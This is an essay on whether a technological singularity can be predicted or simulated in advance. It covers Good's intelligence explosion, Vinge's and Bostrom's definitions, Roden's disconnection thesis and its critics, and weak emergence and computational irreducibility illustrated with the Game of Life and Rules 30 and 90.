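# Can a technological singularity be predicted or simulated in advance?

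## What is a technological singularity, and what would it mean to predict one?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technological progress and transforms the world. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers, computer scientists and philosophers have discussed it since the 1950s. They disagree about most of it, including whether machines or enhanced humans would bring it about, whether it would take hours or decades, and whether people would survive it. Many of them also say that nobody can predict what would come after it. The philosopher David Roden goes further, arguing that any simulation good enough to foresee such a transition would itself be one. How far these claims are right depends on what "singularity" means and what one hopes to know in advance, and writers on the subject are often vague about both.

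### Good's machine and Vinge's singularity

The idea's central mechanism comes from the British statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which each generation of machines designs a better one and human intelligence falls far behind.

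In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) argues that a machine more intelligent than any human could start a series of increasingly intelligent machines. It would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than the best that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, it could design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, and the series leads towards superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. Chalmers sets the threshold at a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument shows only what the machines could do, so Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as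 a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next machine.

This reasoning does not imply that the explosion is unforeseeable. Good himself thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

The word "singularity" has a different history, and the worry about prediction came with it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Chalmers traces the current term to a 1983 opinion article by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge was worried partly about writing science fiction. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* quotes him as saying that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that an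 author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) gave the idea the form most people know. It described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might "wake up"; large computer networks might do so together with their users; interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman; or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Three of the four depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge extrapolated from that trend to predict that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. Because enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before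 2005 or after 2030, a window with four years left as of late 2026.

Vinge expected Good's runaway to follow. Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress speeds up, and that progress includes creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Vinge also thought that people would then have to throw away their old models of the world.

### Three claims under one word

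*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine senses of the term. Only one, the "prediction horizon", concerns whether people can foresee what comes next. Another, the inflexion point, is nearly the opposite of the popular idea of a singularity, because it is the point where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow.

Chalmers distinguishes fewer senses. In the loose sense, a singularity is any case of ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The standard illustration of the strict sense assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are machines running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and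 the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by the end of which there have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers points out that the known laws of physics rule this out, and Sandberg finds that few people, if any, think infinite progress plausible. Vinge (2005) explains in his notes for a later talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, that the mathematical singularity behind the metaphor is a place where some regularity breaks down, and that nothing need become infinite there.

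Chalmers prefers a moderate sense of the term, in which the singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not intelligence grows to infinity or the outcome can be predicted.

The most useful sorting for present purposes came out of an exchange in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson wanted a proper critical examination of Vinge's idea, and, as Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, recounts, he invited 34 people to comment, of whom thirteen did. One was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose comment is among those that Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, later published as a book chapter. Bostrom thought that people were using one word for three distinct claims:

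1. Verticality: technological development becomes extremely fast.
2. Superintelligence: someone creates artificial intelligence that exceeds the human kind.
3. Unpredictability: beyond a certain point people can know next to nothing about what the world will be like.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but it was unclear which of them he meant as part of the definition. If Verticality and Superintelligence turned out true but Unpredictability turned out false, because somebody had worked out in advance what would happen, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong to call it unpredictable. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one that people should settle to avoid talking past one another.

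One of these claims can be true without the others. A slow transition to superintelligence, spread over many decades, would give Superintelligence without much Verticality. Bostrom also considered the opposite case, a world with molecular manufacturing but no superintelligence. Technology there would move very fast by present standards, but in his view no singularity would occur. Unpredictability is a much stronger claim than it looks, because it means that nobody could know more than the little people know now about the world after the transition.

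Building Unpredictability into the definition answers the question before anyone has looked at the evidence. If a singularity is by definition the point past which prediction fails, then nobody can predict past one, whatever the facts about machines, minds or forecasting. The open question then becomes whether a singularity will happen, and we can't answer that without first finding out whether prediction fails.

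This definition has a second oddity, which Bostrom (1997) had noticed a year earlier in *Re: Black Goo*, on a mailing list where another contributor defined the term this way. He objected that it makes the singularity depend on who is looking and when. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, no singularity would occur for him, even if the accelerating change, the feedback loops and the explosion of computing power all went ahead as described. He proposed calling the limit of foresight "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the event.

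Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, a message to the 1998 discussion, partly agreed, granting that a person who became greater than human would more properly see a horizon. He kept "singularity" because "horizon" sounded too much like the technological horizons of the past, to which flexible human minds had been able to adapt, whereas this change would probably be on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. His wording of the claim about foresight also shifted over the years. In 1993 he wrote of "the unknowable". In another message to the same discussion, *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) summarized his position as two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and the progress it yields would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The second claim is much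 weaker than saying that this progress would be unknowable.

Usage remains split over whether a singularity is unpredictable by definition. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry still describes technology accelerating "off the map" into unpredictable regions. The philosopher Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, describes a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which the fate of humans depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents. His definition leaves open whether anyone could foresee the event, as any definition must if it is to be meaningful to ask whether a singularity can be predicted.

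### Four things one might predict

With prediction out of the definition, it turns out that there are several questions about it. Someone who asks whether the singularity is predictable might want to know any of these:

1. whether the transition will happen at all;
2. when it will happen, and how fast;
3. its broad outcome, such as whether humans survive and whether one agent or many end up in control;
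4. its detailed character and value: what the new beings would be like, what they would want and do, and whether the result would be good.

One answer is unlikely to fit them all. In January, a resident of Chicago can be nearly certain that July will be warmer, but can't know whether it will rain on the afternoon of July 14, even though the same physical laws govern both. "The weather is unpredictable" is therefore true of the rain that afternoon but false of the seasonal warming. Many arguments about the singularity rely on similarly broad claims, which can be true of some aspects of it and false of others.

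People already make coherent, though disputable, judgements of how likely a singularity is. Vinge argued in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such large military and economic advantages that a ban would only hand them to someone else. But he also thought it might fail to happen if single neurons do far more computing than most experts believed. In that case, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, rather than the three that optimists estimated, and hardware progress might level off before a singularity occurred. By 2005 he thought the singularity was not certain but was the most likely future without a catastrophe. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half.

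Predicting the timing of a singularity involves both its date and its pace, and someone could get the date right but the pace badly wrong. The period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence is usually called the takeoff. In a 2005 talk, Vinge contrasted a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose beginning and end people might still debate afterwards, with a hard takeoff, which has no obvious precursors and is over in perhaps less than 100 hours. He compared the onset of a hard takeoff to that of an avalanche or an earthquake. His 1993 dates therefore conflict less with his talk of the unknowable than they might seem to, since someone can think an earthquake is likely within thirty years without knowing which week it will happen.

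The broad outcome matters most to anyone who hopes to influence it. Vinge counted both human extinction and a golden age among the possibilities. He also thought people were free to set the initial conditions (the full state of a system at the moment from which a prediction starts) so that things go better than they otherwise would, though he admitted that, as with an avalanche, the right nudge may not be clear. That freedom is of little use if nobody can tell which initial conditions lead to better outcomes.

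It is possible to predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer whose developers did not know which moves it would make. They could predict that it would try to win, and it won. His thesis is that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, but he allows for statistical predictions that do better than chance. A proof that exact prediction is impossible therefore does not rule out less precise predictions of the same thing.

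The case for pessimism is strongest when it comes to predicting what a singularity would be like in detail. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. He illustrated the difference with a dog whose mind has been sped up enormously, doubting that even a thousand years of canine experience would yield a single human insight. People can at least try to imagine a very fast human mind, but with strong superhumanity it is hard to say even what they should be imagining. It may also be hard to predict whether the outcome would be good, because someone could have an accurate description of the world after the transition and still be unable to judge its value.

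### Trends, hindsight and simulation

People can also come to know a thing in quite different ways, and "unpredictable" may mean that one way fails while another works.

The method that takes the least work is to use a formula or a trend. The forecaster picks a few quantities and applies a rule to them to predict the state at a later date, without working out what happens in between. We can predict from the tilt of the Earth that July will be warm in Chicago, without tracking the storms of April and May. Vinge arrived at his window of 2005 to 2030 in this way, by extending the trend in computer hardware. Such a forecast depends on choosing the right quantities, and Chalmers thinks this one used the wrong quantity, because he sees software as the bottleneck for AI and the hardware trend gives no guidance about software. Sandberg advises against taking models of the singularity too literally.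 People have to state their assumptions to build one, and he suggests that seeing how the results change with the assumptions may be more useful than the predictions themselves.

Explanation, unlike prediction, starts from a known outcome and works back to its causes. After a violent storm, a meteorologist can often say which air masses met and why they produced the storm, though no meteorologist could have forecast it a month ahead. An event can therefore be impossible to foresee but understandable in hindsight. People can also predict an outcome they can't explain, as a spectator could have been sure that Deep Blue would win without understanding why its moves were good. Vinge's phrase "less understandable" appears to be about explanation, while Bostrom's Unpredictability is about forecasting, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Whether an explanation succeeds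 also depends on who it is for, since a history of the transition might make sense to the minds it produced but not to the people who lived through it.

Simulation falls between calculating an outcome from a formula and waiting for the event itself. It starts from the initial conditions, as far as they have been measured, and computes each successive state until it reaches the date in question. Forecasters predict tomorrow's weather this way. Vinge described the history of intelligence in similar terms. Under natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator", testing variants as fast as animals live and die, whereas humans can run what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A simulation must finish before the event to predict it, although one that finishes later may still help to explain it.

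*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes two problems with simulation. An exact simulation becomes exponentially more complex the further ahead it looks. A simplified one is practical to run, but its errors accumulate until they overwhelm the result. For weather, these problems affect only computing time and accuracy, because the simulation doesn't produce real weather. Simulating a mind may be different. One of Chalmers's arguments that human-level AI will arrive relies on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. On his account, anyone who runs such an emulation has already built an AI.

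## Why might the arrival of posthumans be impossible to foresee?

Roden argues in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2012) that nobody can know what posthumans would be like, in the respects that matter morally, until some of them exist. His argument does not require an intelligence explosion, or even greater intelligence. He treats Vinge's scenario as one of many possible ways posthumans could arise, and defends a weaker claim, which he calls speculative posthumanism, that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. He does not say that they would be better than us. Because other ways might work where Vinge's fails, the claim could be true even if superintelligence is impossible.

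### The Wide Human and how to leave it

Roden needs an account of what humans are to say when a descendant has stopped being human. He thinks of humanity as one large, spread-out individual with many parts. He does not rely on the traditional idea of a human essence, a property such as rationality that every human must have, because essences seem to play no part in our best scientific explanations of how living things, technologies and societies arose.

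He calls this individual the Wide Human, a network of interdependent biological humans, technologies, languages and institutions. Cities, financial markets and aircraft carrier groups would stop working without people to run them, much as an animal dies without its vital organs. People depend on the network in turn. A child learning to multiply large numbers, for example, uses numerals and routines that earlier people devised. Dairy farming even changed human bodies by favouring people who could digest milk as adults. Anything that depends on the network to function and contributes something to it counts as a wide human, including domestic animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes.

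Roden widens the idea of descent to match. An entity is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process caused by a part of the Wide Human or by another wide human descendant. The ancestral part can be biological, technological or a mixture. An artificial intelligence, an uploaded mind and a genetically altered child could all be wide human descendants, and so could anything they produced.

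With these two ideas he can define a posthuman in two parts. A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if:

- it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
- it is a wide descendant of such a being.

This is the disconnection thesis. A disconnection occurs when part of the Wide Human becomes able to function and reproduce outside it. The second part of the definition covers later generations, who could not leave the Wide Human because they never belonged to it.

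Roden describes the change as going "feral", but actual feral animals are not posthuman under his definition. Farm pigs belong to the Wide Human, and those that escape can live and breed without anyone's help, but they owe that ability to their wild ancestors and not to anything that breeders added. A machine that engineers had made able to find its own materials, power itself and build copies would be a much better candidate. Roden points out that the AI of his day was nowhere near this, since people had to build it, maintain it and power it with other artefacts. The systems of 2026 still run in data centres that people build and supply.

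A disconnection could also be slow and undramatic. Roden imagines descendants who think and communicate in some format unlike sentences, and so have no beliefs like our belief that Lima is in Peru. They might be unable to take part in our society, and we in theirs, so that they split from the Wide Human as a new species splits from an old one. This might take many lifetimes, and it might stay incomplete if some of them could still hold a conversation with us.

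### The argument in steps

Roden's reasons for thinking that disconnections are unpredictable take up a few dense paragraphs. Set out as steps, they run roughly as follows:

1. A disconnection would be unprecedented. The Wide Human has gone through revolutions, such as the change from hunting and gathering to settled life, but no technical change has yet made any part of it able to function outside it.
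2. Many unrelated technologies could cause a disconnection. They need have nothing in common except that they are feasible and that a disconnection is among their possible effects.
3. If a conceivable technology violates no physical principle, the only sure way to show that it is feasible is to produce a working model or prototype.
4. So nobody has reliable grounds for saying which technologies could cause a disconnection while those technologies remain undeveloped.
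5. Once someone has built a prototype of such a technology, the power to cause a disconnection exists, and the process may already be beginning.
6. It is therefore plausible that any disconnection would be diachronically emergent, which means that it would result from a process extended in time and that nobody could infer it from the initial state of that process.
7. If so, nobody can predict the morally important characteristics and effects of a disconnection before it occurs.

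Roden's example of an unproven technology is controlled nuclear fusion. Stars show that fusion happens, but they confine their fuel by gravity, and in his view only a working device could settle for certain whether people can control fusion by other means. Similarly, people would learn that a technology that could produce posthumans was dangerous at about the moment it became dangerous.

Modern programming languages build on the formal languages that mathematicians and philosophers such as George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed in the nineteenth century. Roden thinks that no forecaster of the time could have predicted the global impact of such abstract work, and that we have no reason to suppose we can predict the impact of today's research any better.

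Roden takes the term "diachronic emergence" from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Roden also cites Mark Bedau's related idea of weak emergence, which covers properties that one can derive from a system's parts and rules only by simulating the system.

Roden's claim is about forecasting and leaves open whether posthumans could be explained after they appear. He says diachronic emergence is a one-time event, because once people have observed a disconnection, they can predict others of the same type from the same causes. Posthumans might well defeat our attempts to understand them, but calling them incomprehensible in principle would assume that humans have a fixed, essential limit, and Roden rejects essences. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens, such as beings who could think both in our format and in theirs. He foresees a research field of "Posthuman Studies".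 Since understanding posthumans may have to wait until they exist, he concludes that anyone who wants to evaluate them has an interest in making some or becoming one.

### Ignorance is not emergence

The argument depends most on the step from prototypes to emergence, and the problem with that step can be shown without I. J. Good's machine. A burglar who has never seen the inside of a combination lock can't say which numbers will open it, but a locksmith with the plans can. The burglar's ignorance is therefore no evidence that the lock's behaviour is emergent.

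Roden's premises about precedents, causes and prototypes describe what we don't yet know. To test for emergence in Bedau's sense, we instead imagine an observer who knows every relevant fact about the initial conditions and every rule by which they change, and ask whether even this observer would have to simulate the process to learn its result. The answer doesn't depend on whether engineers have built a prototype yet.

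Humphreys's *Computational and Conceptual Emergence* (2008), which Roden cites, separates inferential, conceptual and ontological emergence, and classes weak emergence as a computational form of the inferential kind. In a later post on The Brains Blog, *Transformational Emergence* (2017), Humphreys describes ontological emergence as an objective part of the world and not just a product of "our epistemic deficiencies", whereas Roden's premises are mostly about such deficiencies.

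The need for prototypes can't be independent evidence for emergence if the reason for believing in that need is that nobody can derive a complicated device's behaviour from its design. That reason may be true for some devices, but it is itself a claim about emergence, so adding it doesn't repair the step from prototypes to emergence.

In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an earlier summary written for the same book, Roden takes a different approach. He derives weak emergence from what he calls a flat ontology, the view that the world contains only individuals of various sizes, with no essences or abstract kinds ranked above them. Disconnections would then be impossible to anticipate without simulations so powerful that they might themselves set off a singularity. I think the derivation fails because a pendulum clock is also an individual made of interacting parts, and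 its behaviour is easy to predict.

Roden may have been relying on another sense of "emergence". In *Flat Ontology II*, Roden (2011) argued that a flat ontology needs emergence because organisms and societies would otherwise be merely ways of keeping track of their parts. In this sense, a whole is emergent if its powers are more than the sum of what its parts do. Such powers can still be perfectly foreseen. A clockmaker knows before assembling a clock that it will tell the time, although none of its cogs does. The Wide Human may be far harder to predict than a clock, given its size and the many ways its parts affect one another, but the evidence for that would have to come from how such systems behave.

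It matters whether Roden has shown that we are ignorant now or that the outcome can be derived only by simulation, because more research can reduce ignorance but cannot give a shortcut to such an outcome. He conflates the two in *Letters from the Ocean Terminus*, a 2016 piece of "theory-fiction". He writes that the disconnection thesis "codifies current levels of ignorance", and a few sentences later he appeals to emergence to explain why prediction fails.

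His concession that emergence happens only once has the same ambiguity. If a pattern in a computer model can be derived only by simulation, that is still true after a hundred runs. Someone who has watched the first run can predict the second, but only from memory. Humphreys also ties emergence to the history of each instance, as Shores (2009) explains in *Cellular Automata and Dynamic Emergence in Humphreys "Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence"*. A pattern that a program builds up step by step is emergent, while the same pattern stamped on paper in one go is not. By that standard, a second disconnection produced by the same long process would be just as emergent as the first, even though people would know more by then.

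The concession may also matter less than it seems. If disconnections can come from technologies with nothing in common, people might learn very little about synthetic organisms from watching one group of uploaded minds disconnect.

### The bomb that physicists calculated first

Roden's argument also relies on a disconnection being new, but people have sometimes worked out new things in advance, as they did with the atomic bomb. Before anyone had set off a nuclear explosion, physicists calculated how much material an explosive chain reaction would need from measurements of how neutrons behave in small samples of uranium and plutonium. They tested the plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945 because they did not fully trust its difficult implosion mechanism. They trusted the simpler uranium design enough to skip a full test, and the first bomb of that design to explode was the one that destroyed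 Hiroshima.

So an unprecedented event can still be inferable. The uranium bomb is also a problem for the premise about prototypes. Its designers had very reliable grounds for thinking it would work, although, as Roden could rightly reply, only a detonation made its feasibility certain. Roden starts from the claim that only a prototype gives a *sure* demonstration, and concludes that without one we have no *reliable* grounds. That doesn't follow, because grounds can be very reliable without being certain.

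Still, the physicists foresaw some things better than others. In a betting pool before the New Mexico test, their guesses at the bomb's power ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual figure was a little over 20,000. In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, correctly warned that a surprise attack with the bomb would lead to an arms race. It would have been much harder to predict that the following eighty years would pass without another nuclear attack.

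The bomb shows that some unprecedented events can be inferred in advance, but it leaves open whether a disconnection is one of them. The physicists had a well-tested theory that connected the explosion to a few quantities they could measure safely on a small scale. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a new kind of agent, such as a posthuman, would want.

Parts of a disconnection may well be foreseeable. An entity that functions outside the Wide Human needs energy, materials, and ways to repair itself and reproduce. Engineers can examine any actual machine to see which of these needs it can already meet without people. The definition alone also has a morally important implication, which is that people could not stop a posthuman simply by ceasing to maintain it. Roden says that speculating about particular technologies yields no substantive information about posthuman lives. That may be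 true of posthumans' experiences and values, but it is too strong if it covers everything that matters to the people who would have to live alongside them.

The example of Boole and Frege is better evidence for Roden because it concerns the distant effects of ideas rather than how a device works. But a forecaster reading Boole's main work on logic when it was published in 1854 would have had to look ahead to the 1940s, when electronic computers arrived. Someone in 1950 was far better placed to say what computers might do, even though most of their effects were still to come.

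On Roden's own account, people might learn which technology could cause a posthuman disconnection once it existed in prototype, and the disconnection might then unfold slowly. If it took fifty years, they would have most of that time to study what was emerging and revise their forecasts. His conclusion that posthumans' important characteristics are unpredictable before the event therefore requires a short gap between prototype and disconnection, as in Vinge's hard takeoff, but his argument doesn't show that the gap would be short.

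### What the book added, and what reviewers doubted

Roden expanded the chapter into a book, *Posthuman Life* (2014), and tightened the definition of a posthuman. Under the original definition, an abandoned ship or a discarded phone might have counted as posthuman because it had lost its function in human life. As Roden (2018) explains in *Disconnection at the Limit*, he therefore required posthumans to be agents. An agent needs only "functional autonomy", the capacity of a self-maintaining system to exploit the world to survive while also becoming useful to other things. It does not need language or the ability to give reasons for its actions.

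The book's theory of technology also supports the premise about many possible causes. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Roden regards technology as self-augmenting, because a technique developed in one field tends to multiply developments in others. On this view, advances have many small causes in unexpected places, and nobody can foresee where they will lead. The reviewer finds this convincing and concludes that we will probably flag dangerous technologies too late, and may notice a major transition only after it has happened.

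That reviewer's main complaint is that Roden says too little about the difference between being an agent and being a moral agent, and that he treats moral autonomy as a matter of reflecting and deliberating well, which leaves out motivation and emotion. The objection makes Roden's pessimism about prediction look more reasonable in one respect. Even if we knew for certain that some future machine would be an agent in Roden's minimal sense, we would know that it could keep itself going, but almost nothing about whether it would care what happened to us.

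*The King of Weird Futures*, a largely admiring review on Utopia or Dystopia, raises a more damaging doubt. It questions why disconnection from the Wide Human should be more likely to produce something very different from us than changes within it. Isolated island populations do drift away from their parent species, as Darwin saw in the Galápagos, but modern technology develops rapidly, continuously and all over the world. A separate enclave, even one far out in space, would lack the Wide Human's leverage to turn a disruptive invention into a transformation. According to the review, real strangeness is more likely to come from something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution that produced many new kinds of animal, than from separation.

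Roden says in his chapter that leaving the Wide Human implies nothing about a descendant's intrinsic properties, so becoming independent need not make it strange. A simple robot that mined an asteroid and built copies of itself might qualify as posthuman, and its designers might be able to describe most of its behaviour years ahead. Conversely, people whose brains were linked into a single collective mind could be very strange and still depend on human farms and power stations.

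But if independence doesn't make a being strange, it is hard to see why it should make one unpredictable. Roden's reasons for thinking posthumans unpredictable are that prototypes don't exist yet, that many technologies might have the same effect, and that basic research has remote consequences. These reasons apply equally to radical changes within the Wide Human. They support the more familiar view that the long-run effects of new technology are hard to foresee, though how hard depends on the technology and the period.

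### Would anyone recognize a disconnection?

Roden has changed his mind more than once about whether people could understand posthumans. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), he wrote that they might be "unintelligible in human terms". In 2012 he conceded that nothing makes them unintelligible in principle. By 2016, in a passage quoted in synthetic zerØ's *dark posthumanism the weird template*, he saw reasons to allow that some could be "effectively uninterpretable".

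Roden's 2018 article argues for this using an imaginary "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own body without losing the ability to make more. He assumes that mental states depend on physical states but that nobody can infer one from the other. If so, a hyperplastic agent could never work out what it would believe or want after altering itself. Concepts such as belief and desire would be useless to it, and because we understand one another through those concepts, we could not interpret it.

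The argument works only if the assumption is very strong. An anaesthetist can predict that a certain dose will make a patient unconscious without having reduced consciousness to chemistry. A hyperplastic agent might likewise learn from experience which alterations tended to change which desires, and it would then still have a use for the concept of desire. Roden calls hyperplasticity an ideal limit that may not be possible in worlds like ours, and offers the example as "salutary not demonstrative".

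In the same article, Roden makes a concession that does more harm to the original argument. If there could be agents we couldn't recognize as agents, we can't use a definition based on agency to tell when a disconnection has happened, and Roden accepts that he has no criteria for this. He also suspects that the Wide Human may be "just another reification of 'us'". The review in Utopia or Dystopia had raised a similar worry. If humans have always been inseparable from their technology, it is unclear why any later stage should count as *post*human rather than as a continuation of human history.

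In 2012 he could say that people would learn from the first disconnection how to predict the next, but they can't learn from an event they have no way of identifying. Without criteria for what counts as a disconnection, a forecast of one could be neither right nor wrong, and failing to predict one would reveal nothing about the future. People could check the answer to a narrower question, such as whether a population of machines can power, repair and copy itself for ten years without human help.

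## Are there processes whose outcome can be known only by running them?

Roden's appeal to emergence relies on weak emergence, an idea the philosopher Mark Bedau worked out for computer models far simpler than any society. People can write down every rule and starting fact of such a model, so they can't mistake ignorance of these for emergence. The remaining question is whether there is a quicker way to find the outcome than running the model. Sometimes there is, sometimes nobody knows, and for certain questions mathematicians have proved that no general method exists.

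### The pattern that takes 1,103 steps to settle

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines a weakly emergent property as a large-scale property of a system that one can derive from the system's rules and external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. The weight of a heap of sand is not weakly emergent, because adding up the weights of the grains gives it directly.

Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, illustrates the definition with John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. This is a grid of cells that all update at the same time by the same local rule. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are live.

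Some patterns are easy to work out by hand. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, because each of them has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside the block has more than two. A blinker is a row of three live cells that turns into a column of three and back again. A glider has five live cells and regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

The R pentomino also has only five cells, arranged a little like the letter R. In the first step, its middle cell dies because it has four live neighbours, and two dead cells come to life, leaving six live cells. Nothing at this stage suggests that the pattern will spread, throw off gliders and scatter debris for more than a thousand steps. By step 1,103 it has settled into blocks, blinkers and a few other simple shapes within an area of 51 by 109 cells, apart from six gliders that travel outwards for ever. Bedau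 asks whether the R pentomino grows without limit, and he thinks the only way to find out is to run the game. The limit to its growth is therefore weakly emergent by his definition.

The philosopher Alan Baker objected in 2010 that simulation alone does not settle even this case. The grid is infinite, so people skip the empty regions, knowing from the rule that a dead cell surrounded by dead cells stays dead. More importantly, running the game for 1,103 steps shows only what the pattern looks like up to that point. To conclude that it will never grow again, someone has to recognize the blocks and blinkers, prove from the rule that they last forever, and show that the gliders will never run into anything. Baker's general point is that a simulation covers only finitely many states, so claims about all future states need mathematical analysis.

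A defender of Bedau can reply that nobody would have known which analysis to do without running the first 1,103 steps. This seems right, and it preserves his verdict on the R pentomino. But his definition requires a clear line between simulation and other ways of deriving a result, and this derivation mixes the two. One repair is to treat emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a derivation needs. The R pentomino would then be more emergent than a blinker but less emergent than a pattern that took a million steps to settle.

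Baker also points out that Bedau's claim is about a system, a property and a starting configuration taken together. In the Game of Life, we can tell without simulation that an empty grid will not grow, but we need a great deal of simulation to tell that an R pentomino will stop growing. Calling the Game of Life "emergent" is therefore incomplete unless we also name a property and a starting pattern.

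Philosophers also disagree about whether weak emergence is a feature of the world or only of our knowledge of it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that it can only be a fact about knowledge, and responds with a metaphysical interpretation. Bedau meant his definition to be objective. It resembles the definition of an irrational number as one that nobody can write as a ratio of whole numbers, which mentions what people can do but doesn't depend on their skill at arithmetic. The dispute mostly doesn't matter for forecasting, because if the shortest derivation is a simulation, forecasters will have to simulate either way.

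### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without a known one

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram developed a closely related idea, computational irreducibility, most fully in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. A process is computationally irreducible if no computation gives its outcome with less work than running it. Finding the state of such a process after a million steps takes at least as much work as computing all million steps. Wolfram recalls in Pioneer Works' *Picture This* that the picture drawn by one simple program, Rule 30, led him to the phenomenon.

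Rule 30 is one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than the Game of Life. Each has a single row of cells, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can be live or dead in eight combinations, and a rule determines whether the new cell is live for each combination. There are therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

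In Rule 90, a new cell is live when exactly one of its two neighbours was live. Starting from one live cell, the rule produces a nested pattern of triangles, and a formula gives the state of every cell in it. After *t* steps, the cell *x* places to the right of the start is live exactly when the binomial coefficient C(*t*, (*t* + *x*)/2) is odd, where C(*t*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *t*.

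To see why, we can treat a route from the starting cell as a series of *t* moves, each one place left or right. A route that ends at *x* must contain (*t* + *x*)/2 moves to the right, so the number of such routes is the binomial coefficient. If *t* + *x* is odd, there are no routes and the cell is dead. Two live neighbours cancel under Rule 90, so pairs of routes also cancel, and a cell is live only if an odd number of routes reach it. After four steps, for example, the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and only the two outermost cells are live.

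The formula also works for very distant steps, because it is quick to test whether C(*t*, *k*) is odd. It is odd exactly when, in binary, *t* has a 1 everywhere *k* does. For example, after a million steps, the cell 48,576 places to the right of the start has *k* = 524,288, which in binary is a 1 followed by nineteen zeros. One million also has twenty binary digits and begins with a 1, so the cell is live. Two places further right, *k* is 524,289, which ends in a 1 in binary, whereas one million ends in a 0, so that cell is dead. Running the rule for a million steps would take about a trillion cell updates.

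Rule 30 looks as simple as Rule 90. A new cell is live if the old left neighbour was live and both the cell itself and its right neighbour were dead, or if the left neighbour was dead and at least one of the other two was live. Starting from one live cell, the middle column begins live, live, dead, live, live, live, dead, dead, and nobody has found a formula for it comparable to the one for Rule 90.

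In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether live and dead cells are equally common in the long run, and whether computing its *n*th cell takes at least about *n* units of work. Finding that cell by running the rule directly takes about *n*² units. His team had computed a billion cells without finding any repetition. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the page of a project on the first question.

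The third question shows that "shortcut" needs a definition. A method that took *n*^1.5 units of work would compute the billionth cell about 30,000 times faster than direct computation, but it would not answer Wolfram's question, which concerns methods that need less than *n*. Wolfram also allows for some "superficial" savings in irreducible processes, without saying exactly which savings count as superficial.

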